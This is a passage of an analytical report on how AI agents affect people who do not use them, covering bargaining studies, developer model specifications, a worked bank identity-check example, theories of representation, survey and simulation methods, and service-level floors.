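| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price gaps were roughly an eighth of that. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the instructions.

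People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. The employees rated each deal on a scale from unfair to one party (1) to unfair to the other (7), and gave an average of 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. These averages could hide unfair deals, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. But the rankings also gave little sign that people noticed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas a customer in a real market would see only her own deal and have even less information to judge it by.

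Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, so it offers only indirect evidence about people who have none. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading things they could do without.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. When the other side had a strong agent, buyers with a weak agent paid 1–2% more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak agent earned 7–14% less than sellers with a strong one. The average price in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect property deals.

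The seller's choice of agent also mattered much more than the buyer's. When the weakest model was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, but when it was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer. A shopper might therefore lose little by having a poor agent, or perhaps none, though the simulation included no human shoppers. Weak agents could also overspend. One small model exceeded its user's budget nearly 12% of the time, and overspending was worse when the budget was low. Much more capable models have since replaced all nine that were tested.

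### Bargaining without an agent

An experiment that did include people bargaining for themselves gave a more encouraging result. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. In one of their three games, players could let an AI delegate take any turn for them. About a third never let it make an offer. These players gained 21.6% more than people had in earlier games without AI, and slightly more than players in the same games who used the delegate. One explanation is that the delegates proposed trades that were better for both sides, so everyone had better offers.

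However, this result is uncertain. It was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. The players had also chosen not to use the delegate, so they may have been better bargainers anyway. In games where the AI only gave advice, players who ignored it did no better than people did in games without AI.

Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to a queue. A chip trader can refuse a bad offer, and a good trade leaves both players better off. An appointment that goes to one patient becomes unavailable to everyone else without their agreement. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that want the same holiday accommodation. One accepts money from the other to give way, then spends it on something its user wants more. Both users might be pleased, but a third traveller who telephones the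 hotel would find the room taken and receive no payment.

### How far personal agents have spread

By December 2026, consumers could get a personal agent quite cheaply. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

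People who set up an agent don't necessarily use it. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* found consumers who said agents were simplifying their lives and saving them money. But TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports almost no use of agents on those companies' services. The companies have reason to prefer that customers use the companies' own apps, but they are also well placed to count how many customers use agents.

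*AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026), published as Muse launched in Britain, reports that British restaurants have had difficulty managing booking requests from AI agents. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) asks whether people who book by hand can still get a table at San Francisco's most popular restaurants, but that remains an open question.

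Amazon blocks AI shopping agents while some other retailers accept them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that eBay and others are preparing policies to block agents, and that some users are getting around them.

Blocking agents would spare people without them some of the competition, but it would shut out disabled customers who can't use a website without one. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent. They expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. If they are right, agents would narrow the gap between the rich and other people who use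 agents, while people without agents would fall further behind both groups.

Many older people may be in that last group. On 19 November 2026, a South Korean newspaper reporter talked to men in their sixties, seventies and eighties around Tapgol Park in Seoul. *AI가 뭔데 이렇게 난리예요?* (한, 2026) reports that most of the older people there did not know the term "AI agent". One man in his seventies, who often asks staff for help with kiosks, couldn't understand how anything could telephone a restaurant for him. Another asked whether the machine would really make the call if he told it to. A man in his eighties could call and text but found it hard to install apps, and one in his sixties felt bad about asking his children for help every time. People in their twenties and thirties told the newspaper that they left bookings and shopping to AI.

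A few men in one park can't represent older Koreans in general, and the interviews weren't about reading ability. More broadly, the article reports that 30.2% of older people have used AI of any kind.

한 also describes Pickle, a Korean app that books restaurants and clinics for its users and telephones call centres. Agents are therefore already booking clinics, although the article reports no case of a patient losing an appointment to one. Reserving some appointments for callers would help protect people without agents, but less so if agents can telephone too.

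### Services designed around agents, and agents that claim for everyone

Sharp and colleagues warn that citizens without agents could be at a disadvantage if public services start to assume that everyone has one. Richer people might also use premium agents to get better results from hospitals and courts.

AI agents could make benefits harder to claim for people who don't use them. Agents can fill in long forms without effort, so if most claims came through agents, an office could add questions with little drop in claims. The extra questions would deter only people who filled in the form themselves. The office might then shorten its telephone hours because fewer people were calling, much as banks have closed branches after customers moved online.

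Sharp and colleagues treat the opposite scenario as equally possible. In it, agents run for the public's benefit make services easier to reach, and could fill in people's forms and look for money they hadn't claimed. Lower-income people stand to gain most from this, because paperwork burdens them most. One person's pension doesn't use up another's, so everybody's claim could succeed at once if the government were willing to pay for the extra claims. Sharp and colleagues point to Taiwan's digital public services as a precedent.

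"Universal basic agency" is the idea that justice entitles every citizen to the use of an agent good enough to be worth having, even if other people have better ones or more of them. It would help those who can't afford an agent. But governments have a mixed record with digital services, and a single supplier might be hard to replace. People with the fewest alternatives would depend most on a public agent and suffer most when it failed. A basic agent might also lose out to faster ones when booking scarce appointments.

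Both scenarios are predictions. Sharp and colleagues want researchers to start by tracking who has agents, and suggest comparing income groups and regions. Comparisons by age and literacy would be just as useful, since even an older person with a good pension may have no agent.

Free access to AI agents would do little for the men in Tapgol Park who could not see what an agent was for. A public agent could look for unclaimed money on their behalf without waiting for them to ask, but it would be acting without their instructions.

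## What would it mean for an AI agent to represent someone who never uses it?

An agent that looked for unclaimed money on behalf of the men in Tapgol Park would have no instructions from any of them. Companies that develop AI models assume somebody is giving the instructions, and they publish documents about who can give them and how the model should treat everyone else.

### Whose instructions count

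*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, operators (such as a bank that uses Claude to answer its phones) and users, who talk to Claude directly. Claude generally trusts them in that order, although users have some entitlements that an operator can't take away.

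Everyone else is a non-principal. Claude should still be honest with the non-principals it deals with and care about their wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". So a person's interests can count even when nobody represents her. But the constitution's human examples of non-principals are people who take part in the conversation. Someone who never contacts the bank is covered only by broader aims, such as being helpful to society.

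OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, has recently moved a little towards considering non-users. The 2025 version aimed at models "aligned with the needs of users and developers" (developers are roughly what Anthropic calls operators) and mentioned other people mainly as possible victims of serious harm. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is still the foundation, but another value is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). "Those affected" is broad enough to include someone who has never used the model.

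This may not protect them much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which previously neither users nor developers could override. Mowshowitz passes on an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice. Still, a safeguard for bystanders is weak if the person who would gain from ignoring it can switch it off. The rules that users can't override mostly concern catastrophes, physical harm and breaking the law, so they are unlikely to cover a pensioner who can't get through to her bank.

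OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue independently. OpenAI's reason is that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society.

### Society and third parties

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes non-users. This is wider than the common view of alignment as a match between an AI system and its user. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these parties at another's expense. An assistant that does exactly what its user wants can therefore be misaligned, because it may harm other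 people.

This includes non-users in the definition of a good assistant, but it doesn't settle what counts as disproportionate. It also treats society as a single party, although people want different things. For example, a fast identity check suits most of a bank's callers but shuts out some of the others.

Agency law covers people who act for other people. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have thought carefully about how an agent should carry out vague instructions, but much less about loyalty and the third parties an agent deals with, which are two central concerns of agency law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an agent who wrongs a third party is liable even if she was following her principal's instructions. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so a claim has to go to a company or person behind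 it.

The *Restatement* also requires agents to tell their principals about facts that bear on their work. A bank clerk who saw customers giving up and didn't tell the bank would arguably be failing the bank as well as the customers.

People who build and study AI agents often recognise that agents affect third parties, but seldom describe what those third parties can do about it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clear in 30. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair what an agent had done. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have someone review it, and that document was about AI design in general rather than a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo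 didn't count ways of notifying people, but they observe that documents which recognised effects on third parties didn't usually provide any procedure for them.

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a single coder did the main classification. Companies may also have safeguards they don't publish, so the figures show only what an outsider can find out. The approach follows an agent's action from the permission behind it to the means of challenging it, so it misses a customer who gives up on a call. She has no action to challenge, because the agent did nothing to her account.

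### Four duties, and a bank's identity check

Asking AI agents to look after non-users could mean several things. The table lists four duties, from least to most demanding. A "duty" here means something developers and operators should build an agent to do.

| Duty | What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming | Avoids wrongs such as deceiving non-users or damaging their affairs | Ordinary limits on its behaviour |
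| Giving weight | Counts non-users' interests when it chooses among permitted actions | Some room to choose |
| Speaking up | Tells the operator how the service affects non-users | Records, and someone who reads its reports |
| Acting on their behalf | Takes steps for non-users, if necessary against the operator's wishes | Authority to act for them |

Suppose a bank's service agent takes 50,000 calls a month. Before it discusses an account, it texts a code to the caller's mobile and asks her to read it out. Of the 1,000 calls from numbers registered to customers over 80, 300 (30%) end at this point, compared with 5% of the other calls. The overall rate is 5.5%, which wouldn't worry anyone at the bank. An older caller is a user and, in Anthropic's terms, a principal only while she is on the line.

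**Not harming** her requires very little. The agent shouldn't freeze her account because she went silent, or tell her there is no other way to reach the bank if there is one. But she ended the call herself, and the check protects her from thieves who impersonate her, so the agent could fulfil this duty perfectly and still lose all 300 calls.

**Giving her interests weight** matters when the bank has left the agent a choice. Say the bank also accepts answers to questions about recent payments, and the agent needs ten seconds to explain this. If it explained the option to everyone, callers would spend an extra 139 hours a month listening. If that saved 150 of the 300 calls, each one would take about 56 minutes of other people's time, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was worthwhile. But the agent could explain the option only to callers who stay silent when it asks for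 the code. If there were 3,000 of them, the extra listening time would fall to about eight hours in total, or just over three minutes for each call saved. Few people would object to that, but nobody would look for this approach if they gave the older callers' interests no weight.

**Speaking up** requires the agent to see more than one call, because a single hang-up doesn't reveal a pattern. The bank would have to give it records of past calls and somewhere to send a report. Askell and colleagues observe that operators often aren't following conversations as they happen, so a remark in a transcript might go unread. A useful report would give the hang-up rates by age and the point at which people leave, and would state that the reason is unknown. Some callers may have no mobile, some may take too long to find the text, and some may be following their bank's advice never to tell anyone their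 security codes.

Both companies' documents appear to allow such a report. In one of the constitution's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug. Claude should also point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. A bank likewise presumably wants its older customers to get through. In passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly wants its model to raise overlooked consequences with both developers and users, then let them decide.

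If a woman hangs up on her bank's automated phone line, an AI agent acting on her behalf could ring her back, ask an employee to let her through without the security code, or file a complaint against the bank in her name. She hasn't authorised any of these. She may have hung up because her daughter was at the door, and an employee who skips the security check at the agent's suggestion could give a thief access to her account.

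The same duties help with the patients whose agents book every free appointment at midnight. A patient's agent shouldn't use false names or hold appointments she doesn't need. It can take other patients into account, with almost no inconvenience to its user, by cancelling promptly when her plans change. But it shouldn't give up her appointment for a sicker stranger, because it knows nothing about the other patients. If it alone held back, the appointment would probably go to the next agent in line. Only the clinic can compare patients, so changing the booking rules makes more sense than relying on each agent to hold back.

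### What makes someone a representative?

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. In one, which she traces to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is someone whom others have authorised to act for them. In another, a representative is someone who must answer to them afterwards, as politicians do at elections. Pitkin thought both views left out what a representative does between being authorised and being held to account. She also discussed people who stand for others by resembling them or serving as a symbol. She argued that acting for others means acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

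The callers didn't authorise the bank's agent and can't dismiss it. The bank can dismiss it, so the agent represents the bank. An agent could in principle learn what callers want and adjust, but Pitkin's own account of representation requires more than that. She thought that the people represented must be capable of judging for themselves, because otherwise someone is merely taking care of them. A representative may go against their wishes, but not routinely, and must be able to explain why this was in their interest. Nearly all the callers over 80 can judge for themselves, but the agent can't respond to their judgement because it loses contact with them when they reject what it is asking for. However well it guessed their interests, it would be closer to a caretaker than to a representative.

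Pitkin also considers an older idea that seems to avoid the problem. In the eighteenth century, Edmund Burke argued that a town with no member of parliament could have "virtual" representation through members from places with similar interests. He added that this wouldn't last unless some people with the same interests had actual representatives. At the bank, older customers who pass the identity check would be the obvious substitutes for those who hang up. They want much the same from the bank, except that they don't need another way past the check.

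To hold an agent to account, people also need to know how its developer wants it to behave. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for Claude mainly for Claude itself to read, and put precision ahead of accessibility. The law professor Yuval Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic thought the document was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suited them better. A version for people with low literacy would probably have to be a recording or a conversation.

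### Guardians, trustees and helpful neighbours

The law allows some people to act for others who gave them no instructions, with safeguards to make up for the missing consent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows a court to appoint a deputy, much like a guardian elsewhere, for an adult who can't make certain decisions. The deputy must take account of the person's past and present wishes. The court should keep the deputy's powers as limited as practicable, and a public office supervises the deputy.

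But the Act presumes that adults can decide for themselves. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone can't, and hanging up on a machine is even weaker evidence. Guardianship might suit a few of the bank's callers, such as those with advanced dementia, but applying it to the rest would take away their right to make their own decisions.

Trustees are a better model because their beneficiaries don't have to lack capacity. A trustee manages property for people who may be infants or not yet born, and who often had no say in choosing the trustee. Trustees must treat beneficiaries impartially and avoid conflicts between their duty and their own interests unless they have permission. Beneficiaries can ask for accounts, and a court can remove a trustee who behaves badly.

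An agent run by the bank could hardly meet the rule on conflicts of interest, because the bank may save money when callers give up. A charity or consumer body could run one instead, under written terms stating whom it served. It would have to publish what it did, and an outside body would need the power to replace it. Older customers would still not have chosen it, but they would have somewhere to complain.

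German law covers people who look after someone else's affairs without instructions, as when a neighbour calls a plumber to a flooded house while the owner is away. The civil code requires the neighbour to tell the owner as soon as practicable and wait for her decision unless the delay would be dangerous.

The most useful rule for AI agents is probably to keep a person's options open without assuming which one she wants. If a caller hung up just before a payment was due, the bank could let its agent postpone the late fee and send her a letter explaining what had happened. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only what the agent did that involved her, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. A short letter could cover all of that, although a customer with low literacy might need someone to read it to her.

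### Loyalty, respect and privacy

If one agent acted both for the bank and for callers against the bank, neither could rely on it. The bank couldn't be sure its own software was following its policy, and a caller couldn't tell when the agent had taken the bank's side. This seems to rule out letting an operator's agent act for non-users in a dispute. It is only a weak reason to stop the agent from speaking up for them, since the bank can reject the advice, or from giving weight to their interests, as long as the bank knows it does so.

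It would also be paternalistic for an agent to assume that people over 80 need help, and it would annoy those who simply don't like talking to machines. Knowles and colleagues made a similar point about older people who prefer to stay offline. A note on a customer's file that she "struggles with technology" could also make the service worse, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues found an earlier Claude model condescending towards users described as less educated. In the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The bank can avoid most of this by offering the alternative check to every caller who goes silent, whatever their age, and accepting a refusal.

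Privacy is a bigger obstacle to acting on people's behalf than to reporting their problems. To find the pattern, the bank has to match phone numbers to dates of birth before it has confirmed who is calling, and some calls will come from a grandson borrowing the phone. It can then discard the names, because a report needs only totals. To ring people back, it would need a list of older customers who have trouble with security checks, which a fraudster would pay well for. Shi and DiFranzo warn that more detailed records can increase monitoring without helping the people affected get anything corrected.

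### Who decides whose needs count?

The agent found a problem among callers over 80 because the bank records its customers' dates of birth, but the bank doesn't record how well they read. An agent that searched this data for struggling groups would find older people and miss people with low literacy, even if its designers meant to be fair. If hundreds of organisations used the same model, one company's choice of which groups to look for could affect millions of people who had never heard of that choice and had no say in it.

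This is a strong reason not to let an agent make the decision. But designing an agent to report on nobody is also a choice, because in practice it gives no weight to the callers who hang up. If the agent reports on them, the decision still belongs to managers, whom customers, courts and regulators can at least question. The bank could publish the list of groups it checks and ask people outside the bank who is missing.

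Another argument is that the whole duty belongs to the bank, which chose the identity check, profits from the service and, unlike its software, can apologise and pay compensation. This argument is right that the bank should answer for the lost calls. It also gives developers a good reason to be careful about assigning a model broad duties towards non-users, since operators could use those duties as an excuse to leave the problem to the model.

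But the bank still needs a way to find out that the problem exists. Clerks could tell their managers about it, even though solving it was the bank's responsibility. If a machine answers every call, no clerk hears the callers give up, so the bank has to build the reporting into the agent or pay people to review the calls.

This won't help if the bank would rather not know. The bank could tell its agent not to keep figures by age, and cite privacy. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. They also want it to be warier of instructions that could do more harm, but a rule about record-keeping looks harmless. Claude would presumably comply, and the callers would then need someone outside the bank to take up their case.

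## How could absent people's needs be learned and counted?

The bank's records show that 300 calls from customers over 80 ended at the identity check, but not why. Anyone trying to help these customers needs to find out what stopped them, most obviously by asking them, but every way of asking misses some people.

| Method | Whom it can reach | Whom or what it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Home visits | People who use neither phone nor internet | People who won't open the door to a stranger |
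| Letters | Nearly everyone with a known address | People who can't read the letter and have nobody to read it to them |
| Calls to a random sample | People who never go online | People who hear badly or fear fraud |
| Community groups | People who distrust institutions | People who belong to no group |
| Helpers | People who already get help | People without a helper |
| Former front-line staff | Problems that came up at the counter | Problems that the new system created |
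| Following up abandoned calls | People who tried recently and gave up | People who never rang |

### Asking people, and asking those who know them

A government can receive many responses to a consultation and still learn little about the people who stay away. More than 11,000 Canadians took part in the consultation on their government's 2026 AI strategy, but *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) points out that these people had selected themselves. A government would learn more about those who stay away by drawing a few hundred people at random and phoning or visiting the ones who are offline.

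How people are sampled can change a survey's results considerably. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) uses a 2022 European survey with two versions. One recruited people at random and telephoned those who couldn't answer online, while the other drew on online consumer panels. In both, adults under 35 were lonelier than people aged 65 and over, but in France the gap was 1.00 points in the random sample and 0.52 in the panel sample, on a scale from 3 to 9. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each version had fewer than 300 older French respondents.

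Even a survey of reading skills can fail to get some answers from poor readers. Das and colleagues examined a question near the end of the OECD's adult skills survey in Canada. Of 11,697 respondents, 1,242 never reached it or didn't answer it, and those who never reached it had much lower skills than the rest.

Helpers are easier to find than the people they help, and they know what goes wrong at home, but they may want something different. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autism, where relatives and carers have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people have asked for accommodation and less stigma. Similarly, a son who is tired of doing his mother's banking might say she needs lessons, when she would rather have a branch. Former clerks can list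 the letters that confused people, although they may also want their jobs back. An organisation should interview clerks before they leave, because what they know goes out of date.

Following up abandoned calls fits the bank's problem most closely. Suppose the bank picks 150 of the 300 calls at random, writes to say that a named employee will ring and will never ask for a code, and gets through to 100 of the callers. Thirty of them have no mobile phone. The 50 it couldn't reach may differ from those it did, so the share of the 150 without a mobile could be anything from 20% (if all 50 have one) to 53% (if none do). Even the lower figure would justify offering another identity check.

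### Agents that speak for a person

Outreach is slow, and few people want to sit through a consultation on identity checks. AI agents might take part on their behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge such an agent by its effect on the group's decision. It needn't copy the person's words, as long as the outcome is worth as much to everyone as it would have been with her there. In simplified form, the agent's error is

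D = max |E[Q(ω)] − E[Q(ω′)]|

where ω is the outcome with the real person, ω′ is the outcome with the agent in her place, and Q is what the outcome is worth to the participants. The maximum covers all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in a group discussion. They used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms. When these models replaced one person or the whole group, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Another model made the prediction, since nobody asked the participants again.

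Each agent in this test worked from the person's own written opinion, which an absent person hasn't supplied. The definition is also less reliable for minorities, because if a procedure ignores an unusual need, a bad representative of someone with that need will score as well as a good one. On one of the two measures, replacing a single person made little difference whichever model was used, probably because the mediator disregarded outlying criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that improve such procedures, and warn against using them to replace accountable people.

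*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities, with 746 Americans taking part. In the first, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on her behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the first method 7.6 on average, the second 6.9 and the third 6.1.

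The researchers report that being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% corresponds to a satisfaction questionnaire, and the same calculation on the 10-point ratings gives just over half. Most participants still preferred to speak for themselves, and one complained that "my agent was steamrolled".

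An agent's influence also depended on its instructions. In 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated her preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those built on Claude Opus 5. Someone who doesn't know to ask for an agent that writes more and cooperates less would therefore lose out to someone who does. An organiser could reduce this disadvantage by giving every agent the same instructions and having each write the same amount.

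All 746 participants came from an online survey panel, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people who are offline. But a community worker could conduct the interview at someone's home, and an agent could use that person's answers in ten consultations they would never have attended. They would need a way to hear what the agent had said for them and correct it.

### What would a model know about people who write little?

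Without an interview, a simulation depends on what the model learned in training. People who are rarely online have written little of the training text, and people with low literacy have written even less. The model would have to rely mostly on what charities, doctors, journalists and relatives have written about them. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet.

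In a study with 3,200 people, Wang and colleagues asked four language models from 2023 to answer as members of particular groups. They compared the models' answers with those of real members and with outsiders' imitations of those members. The models' descriptions of life with impaired vision were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked to give a visually impaired person's views on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal and attribute it to training text that seldom records who wrote it.

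The models also gave much less varied answers than real people did, a problem the researchers call flattening. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it tends to leave out less common experiences. Making the output more random didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. The study included people aged 59 to 77 but didn't identify them as especially misportrayed, and it didn't cover literacy.

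Newer models can still portray older people very inaccurately. Li and colleagues prompted three of them to answer the loneliness questions as a younger or older person in each of four countries. The table gives the average scores for France; higher scores mean more loneliness.

| Source | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of people | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
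| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |

Mistral's model estimated that older people were the lonelier group in France, Italy and Poland, and OpenAI's Terra did the same for Italy and Poland. DeepSeek's model got the gap between age groups in France nearly right, but only because it underestimated loneliness in both groups by similar amounts. A council that relied on Mistral's estimates would have looked for loneliness in the wrong age group.

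These simulated people had only an age group, a country and a date. Giving models more information about each person helps a little. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the background and past survey answers of Dutch people. The best version matched about 54% of their later answers, compared with 48% for a model given no information about them. Its accuracy did not differ much by age, but all the people belonged to an online panel, and the models were least accurate for those who gave unusual answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated Americans using their answers to more than 500 questions, and the simulations were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

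Low literacy is particularly hard for a language model to imitate, because the model can't easily suppress its reading ability. The nearest test, *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026), used charts. A Claude model told that it was someone who struggles with most charts answered 75% of the questions correctly, the same as when it was told it was an expert. Real people averaged about 65%. An agency that tested a confusing form on a simulated reader like this would probably conclude that the form was fine.

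Developers also use simulated customers to test AI service agents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 18 online shopping tasks. On tasks where the simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, Americans succeeded 39% of the time. On tasks where the simulated customers always failed, real people succeeded in 31% of attempts. The service agent ran on GPT-4o, which much better models have since replaced, but simulated customers can mislead testers of a better agent too.

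Some descriptions of simulated customers contain very little detail. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes an older user only as a retiree in her seventies with digital skills typical of her age, so the model has to fill in what those skills are.

### Where simulation can help

A simulation can still suggest things to check. Das and colleagues built 3,200 simulated Canadians from the adult skills survey, including 48 based on people who had never used a digital device. Those 48 expected to benefit from the government's AI policies 12% of the time, compared with 63% for simulated heavy technology users. The descriptions given to the model stated how much technology each person used, so the gap may only reflect the model's assumptions. But one simulated conversation raised the possibility that a training allowance could reduce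 someone's welfare payments, and an official could check whether it does in a few minutes.

Simulation can also make a small amount of real evidence more useful. According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), about 100 real answers can be enough to bring simulated estimates for a population or subgroup to within 5% bias. Using most of those answers to correct the simulation's results works better than training the model on them. But the 100 people must include some of those who are usually absent, or the correction will only address the simulation's errors about other people, so the visits and phone calls needed to reach them have to be funded first.

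### Averages, groups and floors

Once an agency knows something about the people it misses, it has to decide how to count them. In the invented example, a machine resolved 820 of 1,000 cases and failed 180 people. Those 180 were 40 of the 800 who found it easy to use and 140 of the 200 who didn't. If the agency adds a staffed line for the 180, and the staff resolve 80% of their cases, as they did before, 144 more cases are resolved. Of these, 112 are among the 200 who didn't find the machine easy to use.

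| Arrangement | Served, of all 1,000 | Served, of the 800 | Served, of the 200 | At least 75% of each group? | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for everyone | 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes | 1,000 |
| Machine for everyone | 82% | 95% | 30% | No | 0 |
| Machine for the 800, staff for the 200 | 92% | 95% | 80% | Yes | 200 |
| Machine first, then a staffed line | 96% | 99% | 86% | Yes | 180 |

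Reporting each group separately reveals the loss that the average hides, but a manager could still accept it. A floor prevents that by ruling out any arrangement that serves less than 75% of any group, however high its average. The agency can then choose the remaining arrangement with the highest average.

Here that is the staffed line, which raises the number served among the 200 from 60 to 172 and leaves staff with 18% of their original cases. It does better than sending all 200 straight to staff because some of them can use the machine and because it also serves most of the 40. Where to set the floor is a political choice. At 85% only the staffed line would pass, and at 90% no option would.

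### What the staffed line assumes

These results assume that everyone the machine fails to serve goes on to the staffed line. If only a share p of them do, the agency serves 60 + 112p of the 200. To reach the floor of 150, p must be at least about 0.8, so the arrangement fails if more than a fifth of these people hang up first. If half of all 180 gave up, the average would still be 89%, but the agency would serve only 58% of the 200.

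The staff must also succeed as often with the cases the machine couldn't resolve as they did with the public as a whole, although these cases are likely to be harder. If they resolved only 60% of them, the agency would serve 144 of the 200 and just miss the floor.

A staffed line that handles 18% of the cases could cost much more than 18% of the old office's budget. If 30% of that budget went on rent, training and management that the agency can't cut, the line would cost that 30% plus 18% of the remaining 70%, or about 43% of the old budget. If each case also took twice as long, it would cost about 55%. The machine costs money too, so the saving could be much smaller than it first appears.

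### Counting everyone entitled

So far the example has counted only people who contact the agency. Suppose another 100 people are entitled to its help but never get in touch, and all of them would find the machine difficult. The group who find it difficult then grows from 200 to 300, and the agency serves 172 of them, or 57%. This is below the floor, though the service has not changed. The old office, with its 160 successes, would have served only 53%.

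Economists call this measure take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit. To reach 75% of the 300, the agency would have to serve 53 of the 100 who never call. If staff resolve 80% of cases, they would have to find at least 67 of those 100. A better phone line can't find people who never call, so the agency would need visits and community groups to meet the target.

A bank or a surgery can easily count the people it should be serving, because it has a list of its customers or patients. An agency that pays people on low incomes has to estimate from surveys or tax records how many qualify, and a restaurant can only compare its customers with the local population. Some people who qualify for payments will have decided not to claim. The agency should ask a sample of them whether that was a free choice before it counts them all as people it failed to reach.

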